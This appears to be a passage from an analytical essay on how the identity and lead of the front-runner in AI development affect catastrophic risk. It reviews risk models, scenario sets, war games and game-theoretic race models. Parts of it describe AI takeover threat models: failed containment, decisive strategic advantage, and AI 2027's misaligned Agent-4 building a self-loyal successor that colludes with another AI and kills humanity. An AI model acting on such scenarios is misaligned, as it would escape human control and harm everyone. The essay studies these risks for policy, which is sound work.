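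- Such an AI is possible.
- Somebody builds the initial system.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities. They divided the second condition by technical design, such as whether the system copies a human brain, instead of by who builds it. Still, the leader would make a difference in at least four places in their tree.

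The first is whether a project goes ahead. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards could stop risky research, but note that one country's board might have no authority over projects elsewhere and might miss secret ones. A military laboratory would probably be harder to stop than a university.

Containment depends on the leader's motives as well as its skill. Developers might not contain their AI because they lack the means, think containment would fail, or want the AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. A government that feared defeat in war could easily have that last motive. A leader might also make no attempt to give the system safe goals, which is one of the failures in the tree. An adversary could also interfere with the safety work. Barrett and Baum's examples are a rogue member of the team, a competing team and a misguided governing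 body. A project's exposure to each would depend on who runs it and who fears it.

The leader would therefore be a common cause, a single fact that changes several branches at once. Leaving out a common cause can make the combined probability wrong even when each separate probability is right. For example, a careful leader and a careless one might be equally likely to build the system. Containment and goal safety might each have a 20% chance of failing under the careful leader and an 80% chance under the careless one. The average chance of failure for each is 50%, so a modeller who ignored the leader would put the chance that both fail at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The correct figure is (0.2² + 0.8²) / 2, or 34%, because failures cluster under the careless leader.

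Barrett and Baum combine their tree with influence diagrams, in which arrows show how one factor changes the probability of another. A modeller could add the leader as a new node with arrows to all four places in the tree, without changing the rest of it.

### Projects and lead times in MTAIR

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) used software that can combine probability estimates to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk. The model's basic unit is a "project". According to *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the posts that explain the model, a project could be a team in a technology company, a state-owned laboratory, a military or a rogue actor. MTAIR models whether there is a clear leader and how far ahead it is, but does not give different values to these types of project.

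Another post, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, covers whether, once high-level machine intelligence exists, one or a few projects will hold most of the capability or many comparable systems will share it. A sudden jump in capability favours a single leader, because one project will presumably make the jump first. High fixed costs also favour concentration by keeping competitors out. If AI systems can easily trade knowledge and improvements to their code, the leader's advantages are more likely to spread. MTAIR models a government crash programme separately, because such a programme could concentrate research that would otherwise stay dispersed.

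According to the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects concentration, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson expect wide distribution. One project's conduct could decide the outcome if Yudkowsky is right. If Christiano and Hanson are right, the leader is one of several powerful actors, and a model that scores only the leader omits most of what affects the outcome.

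MTAIR also connects the length of the lead to the chance of world domination. One of its routes compares the lead with the time a project would need to outgrow the rest of the world economy. In a simplified version, the project begins with a share *s* of world output and doubles its own output every *d* months while everyone else stands still. It reaches half of world output after this many months:

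d × log₂((1 − s) / s)

A project that starts at 1% of world output and doubles its output every two months would take about 13 months to reach half, so a 15-month lead would be long enough but a six-month lead would not. MTAIR treats half of world output as an upper limit on what domination requires, because people have seized power with much less. Hitler, for example, took over Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, without first acquiring half its economy. But governments, laws or rival AI projects might stop the leader before it got that far.

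In the model, a lead project causes catastrophe if it gains a decisive strategic advantage and is misaligned. It can be misaligned because its AI has the wrong goals or because its AI obeys people who are willing to cause a catastrophe. The type of actor would matter most in the second case, which Carlsmith left out. The type of actor would affect how likely the project's members are to use an obedient AI to seek domination and what they would do if they achieved it.

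MTAIR includes three catastrophes that could happen even if no project became dominant. AI systems might pursue flawed versions of human goals until the damage became irreversible, AI systems might collectively take power, or people might use AI to compete so hard that they destroyed most of what they valued. The model doesn't cover worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned systems, so it cannot represent a careful leader with a careless follower.

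*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which safety measures to prioritise. Adding a variable for who leads AI development would not solve this by itself. Modellers would still have to estimate how often containment fails at a company compared with a government ministry, and at present that estimate would rest mostly on judgment.

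### How scenario sets code ownership and geopolitics

Scenario sets avoid some of this difficulty because they can describe a future without estimating its likelihood. In the first set of 2030 scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), ownership is part of one of five uncertainties, which also covers how accessible AI systems are, what infrastructure they run on and what limits them. This makes ownership hard to isolate. A company's closed model and a state's closed model may be equally inaccessible to the public, but different people control them.

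The scenarios in the Government Office for Science's AI 2030 report, such as AI "Wild West" and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, are named after conditions rather than leaders. When ownership comes up in the policy discussion, it is partly as a question of market power. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, highlights the possibility that a few firms will control frontier AI, and the role of competition rules against practices such as exclusive access. Those rules could limit what a leading company does to its customers and rivals, but they would do little to make it test its models properly.

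The Government Office for Science's 2026 update uses the same method with six uncertainties, and cites dramatic shifts in geopolitics as one reason for the revision. Its five new scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These names also refer mostly to the pace of change and its economic effects. That focus is reasonable for British officials, who can do little about which foreign developer leads and have to prepare for the consequences either way.

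*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a report by the American research institute RAND, gives leadership a more central role. Its eight futures differ in how centralised the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is and in who benefits geopolitically, such as the United States or its adversaries. The futures illustrate how a feature of the technology's development, centralisation, could go together with an outcome, the geopolitical beneficiary. They cannot show how often a centralised American project would leave the United States ahead.

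Another RAND report examines when an early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance. It describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage erodes. If that view is right, scenarios in which the first developer shapes the next few decades give that developer too much influence.

CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, is a European think tank that used a more explicit coding for its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* scenarios. It chose nine parameters, each with the value yes or no, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Two of the parameters describe the lead:

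- "Clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The developer can be a company, a government effort or a multilateral consortium.
- "Narrow US AI leadership margin over China" means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

CFG expects a clear front-runner to have more time for alignment research and to be easier for governments to control. It also suggests that a large American lead could reduce the pressure for an arms race and help the United States shape safety standards. Other parameters record whether the two governments have launched big rival projects and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict advanced AI.

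This coding measures the size of the lead but not the type of actor, so a company and a government that are each a year ahead get the same value. It also has no separate value for a Chinese lead. If China were ahead, the American developer would still be "less than 1 year ahead", so that future would count as a narrow American lead.

CFG then discarded combinations it considered implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant. One rule removed every future with a clear front-runner, a narrow American margin and no international agreement, which is 64 of the 512. In explaining this rule, CFG describes the narrow margin as an American lead of at least a year, the opposite of its own definition. Under the actual definition, an American front-runner could never have a narrow margin, because it would be a year ahead of China too. The only possible futures the rule removes are therefore those in which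 somebody outside the United States, most obviously a Chinese developer, is a year ahead. A reader of the scenarios could conclude that a clear Chinese lead is implausible, when the method had excluded it.

The parameters also don't determine how a scenario ends. CFG first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but outside experts persuaded it that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so it wrote both endings. It also assumed that the computing power used in the largest training runs initially grows threefold a year in Big AI, where private companies dominate, and by a factor of 3.25 in both Arms Race and Diplomacy. States that race and states that eventually cooperate therefore start with the same growth rate, and the scenarios differ because of later events.

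### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project told one story in much more detail in *AI 2027* (2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, which helps keep the gap small. By October 2027, OpenBrain is only about two months ahead when its researchers find evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

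In the race ending, the committee carries on, largely because a pause could let China catch up. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to humans. The successor gains influence over the American government and the economy, strikes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and eventually kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American competitors. The company builds systems it can understand better, and humans stay in control, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

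The lead is about two months in both versions when the committee votes, so its size cannot explain why the endings differ. The lead is an argument for racing, which the committee accepts in one version and rejects in the other. The slowdown ending then concentrates American computing power in one company, which lets it do more safety work without falling behind. Neither version shows what would happen if OpenBrain were a year ahead. The committee might find the pause easy, or it might feel less urgency about China and never take over the computers of OpenBrain's competitors.

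DeepCent's conduct also matters in both endings. Its AI is misaligned even when OpenBrain's is safe, so the American side still has to bargain with a dangerous system. No version has a Chinese company, a European laboratory or a multinational project in the lead. The story is therefore useful for studying how an American company might behave under Chinese pressure, but it provides almost no basis for judging whether an American lead is safer than the alternatives.

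Scenario authors also read and advise one another, so agreement between their scenarios is weaker evidence than it appears. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, and it used *AI 2027*'s computing power projections as a benchmark for its own. If both groups expect a close race between the United States and China, they did not reach that view independently.

A detailed story can also misdirect readers' attention. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that popular fiction can fix attention on extreme or misleading possibilities, because what entertains an audience is not necessarily a good guide to the future. He was writing about novels, films and games, whereas *AI 2027* comes with forecasts that readers can check. Even so, its readers may remember the spies and the committee vote more clearly than the assumptions behind them.

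### What players do when they lead

War games put participants in opposing roles, with no scripted ending, to see which strategies emerge. Avin argues that surveys, by contrast, show what people think but not why. His review of methods led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the development of advanced AI in which players act as technology companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. Players choose research and policies over several rounds, and facilitators decide the results.

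The fullest account of the game is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, who drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Across these games, races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

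The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*. Participants typically played the leading American company, the US government, China and the AI systems themselves. Having someone play the AI is an advantage over modelling technology as a fixed hazard, because the other players must deal with something that may be deceiving them. But whether humans lose control can then depend on the goals that the AI player is given or chooses. A player who believes that advanced AI will scheme can make it scheme, and the game then looks like evidence for that belief.

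These exercises are best at exposing mechanisms. If the player running the leading company repeatedly cuts testing after learning that a rival is close, planners have found a pressure worth taking seriously, even if they can't say how often it would prevail in reality. Games are also good at revealing moves that a single author would miss, because the other players are looking for them.

War games are much worse at ranking leaders. A designer who divides the players into an American team and a Chinese team makes national rivalry the main axis, and a player who expects Beijing to race will play Beijing that way. If the people in the Chinese role have no experience of Chinese government, their choices mostly reflect how outsiders imagine it. The account of *Intelligence Rising* also comes from people who designed and ran it. They saw more of the games than anyone else, but they were also likely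 to notice the dynamics they had built the game to explore.

A stronger test would change one fact at a time. Organisers could randomly assign games to start with a company or a government in front, always with a six-month lead, and have independent observers record how much testing the leader did and whether anyone lost control of an AI. This would take many games. Even with all 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, split evenly between the two starting positions, such an experiment would have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points in how often disaster occurred. It would probably have missed a moderate effect, such as a fall from 50% to 35%.

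## What game theory says about the leader's safety choices

In a game-theoretic model, the modeller can change the size of the lead, or one trait of the leader, while holding everything else fixed. Doing the same with war games would take hundreds of games. But the model's results follow from the modeller's assumptions about what each player wants and how the race works, not from observations of real developers. Such models are most useful for working out which facts about a leader could matter, and why.

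### How a lead pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers extend its model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

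Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) therefore gives the winner's expected payoff as its own safety level, and each loser's as (1 − *e*) times the winner's safety level.

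Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the follower by Δ. The leader considers a safety level *s*, and the follower decides whether to overtake:

1. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, because it starts Δ behind. It can then expect almost *s* − Δ.
3. Overtaking does not pay if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

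The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this result, which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Lower safety levels could also be stable, but only if the follower kept its own precautions so low that it would regret winning.

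With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it loses and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is 1 with the same lead, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

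A lead of 0.2 means that the follower would have to skip a fifth of all possible precautions to catch up. If complete precautions took ten months, this would be a lead of two months, about what OpenBrain has in *AI 2027* when the committee votes. But if they took 20 months, the same two months would be a lead of only 0.1. So to predict the leader's safety from its lead in months, we also need some idea of how long complete precautions take.

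The model's harshest assumption is that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance were instead 15%, and precautions reduced it in proportion, the follower would overtake whenever it could, since even with no precautions it would have an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. A leader that is 0.2 ahead would have to limit its own safety to 0.2 to stay in front of a follower with no precautions. The risk of disaster would then be 0.15 × 0.8 = 12% for any enmity above about 0.03. The size of the lead still determines how careful the leader can be, but lowering enmity reduces the risk much less than in the original model.

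### Giving the players different traits

The players in Armstrong and colleagues' model are interchangeable. Their capabilities come from the same range, they all have the same enmity towards one another, and precautions protect them equally well. If an American company and a Chinese ministry swapped places and the size of the lead stayed the same, the leader's safety level would not change. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer either as leader unless someone gives them different traits. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement but do not include them.

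If the two actors' enmity could differ, only the follower's enmity towards the leader would limit the leader's safety, because only the follower decides whether to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety would be 0.3 if the follower's enmity were 1, and 0.6 if it were 0.5. The leader's own enmity would have no effect, because the leader would rather win at that safety level than lose, however it feels about the follower.

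This has an odd consequence. Suppose developer A would find B's success as bad as a disaster, while B would mind A's success only half as much. A would run its project at a safety level of 0.6 if it led by 0.3, but B could manage only 0.3 with the same lead. The more hostile developer would be less likely to cause an accident, because its rival has less reason to race. (What A would do to B with a working system is another matter, and the model leaves it out.)

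In practice, B's enmity towards A probably depends on how B expects A to behave after winning. A government that openly planned to dominate its rivals would give them a strong reason to overtake it, and would then have to cut precautions to stay ahead. A coalition that promised to share the benefits might be able to do more testing, even if its engineers were no more careful. The leader's identity could therefore affect safety even if all the potential leaders were equally competent and conscientious, though the effect would be weak if complete neglect of safety carried only a modest risk.

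Bova and colleagues model one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, in which developers pledge to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If the pledged share is τ, and developers consider the donations *d* times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*). If every developer pledges half, *d* is 0.2 and enmity starts at 1, enmity falls to about 0.56, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. They find that developers would have the most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous, but acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

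### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three assumptions about information. Nobody might know any team's capability, including their own; each team might know only its own; or everyone might know everything. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams, where the capability range is the largest possible difference between the teams:

| What teams know | Enmity 1, capability range 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability range 1 |
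|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the situation. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also cut its precautions if it sees a strong follower just behind. The danger of public capabilities matters more when capabilities vary widely or enmity between teams is high.

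The result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it by making the outcome partly a matter of luck. If one state's score is *k* higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

In the model, *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

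In their model, publishing capabilities leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, but leads those that discover they are close to cut safety drastically. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Albert Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb fits the first case. He later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

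Whether it is wise to publish the true ranking of AI developers therefore depends partly on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas. If transformative AI comes from making today's systems bigger, decisiveness may be high, and news of a close follower could do real harm. If it needs a new idea, such news should do less harm, because a follower could get lucky anyway.

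Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing state affect the risk of disaster, for example because its own unsafe system could cause one. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's, because each state gets less protection from its own precautions and has more reason to rely on the other's. A careful leader with a careless follower close behind is in a similar position.

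### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same kind of contest to study a pause on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. Each of two states chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score but lowers its safety level to 0.85, so a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

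A higher value of the newer model's uncertainty parameter, σ, makes luck more important, whereas higher decisiveness makes it less important. With σ at 0.1, two tied states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one of them pauses alone, its chance falls to 18%. A leader that is 0.2 ahead starts with an 88% chance and still has 62% if it pauses alone. A moderate lead therefore lets a state pause without expecting to lose, which is the same basic effect as in the older model.

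The payoffs differ in an important way from those of Armstrong and colleagues. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, but a catastrophe costs both states *C*, which has no upper limit. For state *i* facing state *j*, the expected payoff is:

P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*j* wins) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the cost of catastrophe above which a state would rather pause. Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, *B* be (1 − *s*) / σ, and *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The thresholds are:

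- if the rival pauses: *C* = *Wq*(1 − exp(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1
- if the rival races: *C* = *sWq*(exp(*B*) − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

For a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with σ at 0.1, they work out as follows:

| Choice | Minimum *C*, states tied | Minimum *C*, leader 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | None |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
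| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

These thresholds produce four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. Both states race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

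At parity, the states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. With a lead of 0.2, they are in Preemption below 1.4, in Subversion between 1.4 and 3.6, and in Safe Harmony above that. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 5), the lead helps a great deal, because it moves the states from Trust, a fragile coordination problem, to Safe Harmony, where a pause suits both sides.

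But if *C* is 2, tied states that trusted each other might both pause, which would leave no risk of catastrophe. A follower that is 0.2 behind would race even if the leader paused, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe would then be about 6% (0.38 × 0.15), compared with 15% if both raced. So a larger lead makes the leader more cautious but can make the follower less cautious.

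The winner's advantage, *W*, has a similar effect here to that of enmity earlier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a follower that is 0.2 behind will join the leader's pause once *C* reaches 2.2, instead of 3.6. More uncertainty also favours pausing. In a winner-takes-all race, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

The model makes pausing look too attractive because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize safely. That describes a slow, perfectly safe race, not a moratorium in which nobody builds superintelligence. A real moratorium would postpone the prize, perhaps for decades, so the cost of catastrophe would have to be higher to make pausing worthwhile. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This may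 well be evidence of growing concern, but it isn't enough to determine whether any government puts *C* at 1 or at 10.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion about dissatisfied followers through different reasoning. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time and repeatedly choose whether to deploy it, deploy a less capable but safer version, or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so it is safer to keep the follower behind.

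If the states are highly adversarial and the follower is fairly capable, the follower will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. If it catches up, it no longer needs to take that gamble, so the shared risk falls. A medium-sized lead between such states may therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a lead so large that the follower gives up. A leader might offer such a follower something in exchange for restraint, and *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology.

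Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety techniques can partly offset their own benefits, because a state that was holding back a technology as too dangerous may deploy it once it becomes somewhat safer. If a leading laboratory published a partial fix for a common failure, a follower might decide that its own system was now safe enough to deploy.

### Deploying first because a rival might

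Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much bleaker conclusion about the cost of catastrophe. He considers the last stage of a race, when two players can deploy AGI, meaning AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets most of its value *V* while the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise, both suffer a loss *D*:

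- leader's payoff: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower's payoff: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The loss from catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a player compares the two positions. For example, suppose safe deployment is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, deployment costs the leader 10, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the chance of safety is 70%. The leader expects −240 and the follower expects −300. Each player would rather deploy first, even though it expects deployment to do it great harm. If the loss were 10,000, leading would still be better by the same 60 points.

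This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that both states pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough. The two models differ in what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of failure, so holding back does not lower the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win and build the system safely. If both of Tan's players could agree to wait, each would get 0 for the time being instead of −240 or −300, and might later deploy a safer system. His cancellation result therefore applies to a player who is sure that somebody will deploy now, and we can infer little from it about earlier stages of development.

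The leader's identity becomes important once Tan lets players disagree about who is safer. If a player thinks its own system has a higher chance of being safe than its rival's, it has an additional reason to go first:

saviour premium = *D* × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

In the example, a player that rates itself 70% safe and its rival 60% safe gains a premium of 100, which raises the advantage of leading from 60 to 160. This premium grows with the loss from catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may feel the strongest need to build it first. Each player may also believe it is the safer one, and then both hurry even though at least one is wrong.

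The same formula can also justify restraint. If the player thought its rival was 80% safe, the premium would be −100 and the player would be 40 points better off following. So a developer that could convince others of its good safety record might slow them down as well as protect them. Tan also shows that sharing the prize removes the motive to rush. If leader and follower split the value equally, going first brings no benefit and still costs *I*.

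### Slowing down while ahead

In most of the models so far, players choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

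Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) either stays constant or grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α greater than β.

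In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races up to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until the threshold or the other firm catches up. If that distance is zero, the leader slows immediately. If the threshold is far behind, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting. Tied firms on the threshold advance along it together at speed *g*.

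The comparison between the two joint outcomes is simple when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. If both move along the threshold, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster might end them:

- value of pacing together: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- value of racing together: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

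Pacing is worth at least as much when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), meaning that the hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth both firms give up by slowing down. Faster safety research makes this condition easier to meet, because the firms then have to slow down less.

Equilibrium depends on more than this condition, because each firm controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Below the lower cutoff, a firm would abandon joint pacing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races.

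One of their examples sets α to 2, β to 1, *r* to 3 and *g* to 0.5. With these values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both equilibria exist. (In their version, the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, at a rate that gives racing from the threshold the same value as a constant 0.9 would.) If firms are tied at the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each and racing together 0.345, but neither can get the better outcome by slowing down alone.

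Now suppose one firm is 0.1 ahead and sits exactly on the threshold. Racing is worth 0.345 to it. If it slows down, its rival draws level after a while. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if both firms then keep to the threshold, but 0.340 if the rival goes on racing and the former leader joins in. The leader will therefore slow down if it expects restraint in return, but not otherwise. What it expects could easily depend on whether the rival is in the same city or under a hostile government.

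Larger leads discourage caution in this example. A leader on the threshold benefits from letting its rival catch up only if its lead is less than about 0.29. With a bigger lead, it prefers to keep racing, because being ahead is profitable and waiting for a distant rival would use up that advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader keeps the whole prize as long as it finishes first, so it can use its entire lead for precautions. A real leader's willingness to use its lead for safety may depend on whether it earns money from being ahead today or mainly hopes to win something at the end.

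Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that deploy new capabilities after a fixed lag and hide them until then. A firm can then build a lead before its rival notices that it has broken their understanding to go slowly. With the same numbers, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough that a firm that cheats could gain no more than about 0.3 before discovery. At still lower hazards no lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff pacing is sustainable with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced models, could help by tracking firms' internal progress.

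Openness is therefore useful here, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found it harmful. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. When firms choose repeatedly, each can go slowly as long as it sees the other doing so. Repeated choice seems closer to AI development, where companies release models several times a year, although the last decision before a decisive breakthrough might be more like a single choice.

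### Measuring what the models assume

None of the models above explains how the leader got ahead, which could matter when testing them. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), nobody has a head start, and players who skip safety move faster but risk a setback. If skipping safety makes players 50% faster and the goal is close, everyone would do better under universal caution when the chance of a setback exceeds 33%. But players tend to copy whoever is doing well, and careless behaviour still spreads when that chance is below about 78%.

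If real leads arise in this way, a possibility Carlsmith also raised, comparing developers with long and short leads would mislead researchers about how a lead affects safety. They would have to find leads with another cause, such as a sudden chip shortage that held back one rival but not another.

Most of the numbers in these models, including those for enmity, the cost of precautions and the speed of safety research, are illustrative. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys covered the effects of AI in general, not what a racing state would add. Using the models to compare a company with a government would require showing that the two differ in at least one relevant trait, such as how much rivals fear them or how well they hide their progress.

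Companies and governments may also differ in how much they value avoiding catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, and the two economists note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. A government might do so, since its own citizens would be among the victims. But it might also care more than a company about coming second to a foreign power, which would raise *W* along with *C*. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a company that is behind, with *W* at 0.7 and *C* at 2.5, would join the leader's pause. If a government took that company's place and this raised *W* to 1 and *C* to 3, the government would race.

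## Who leads now, by how much and for how long

In most race models, the size of the lead affects how careful the leader can be without being overtaken, so applying these models to the present requires measuring the lead. In September 2026, the leader was an American company, either OpenAI or Anthropic depending on the index, and it was probably only weeks ahead of the other. The best Chinese models were about six months behind. These measurements cover existing language models and are a rough proxy for closeness to transformative AI, which might depend on abilities that today's tests miss.

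### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it, which resemble those used to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model:

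expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so a model doesn't have to take every test. The scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that new results can shift the scores of old models, because all the scores are fitted together. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

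To turn points into time, we need to know how fast the top score is rising. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. That gives:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / 14

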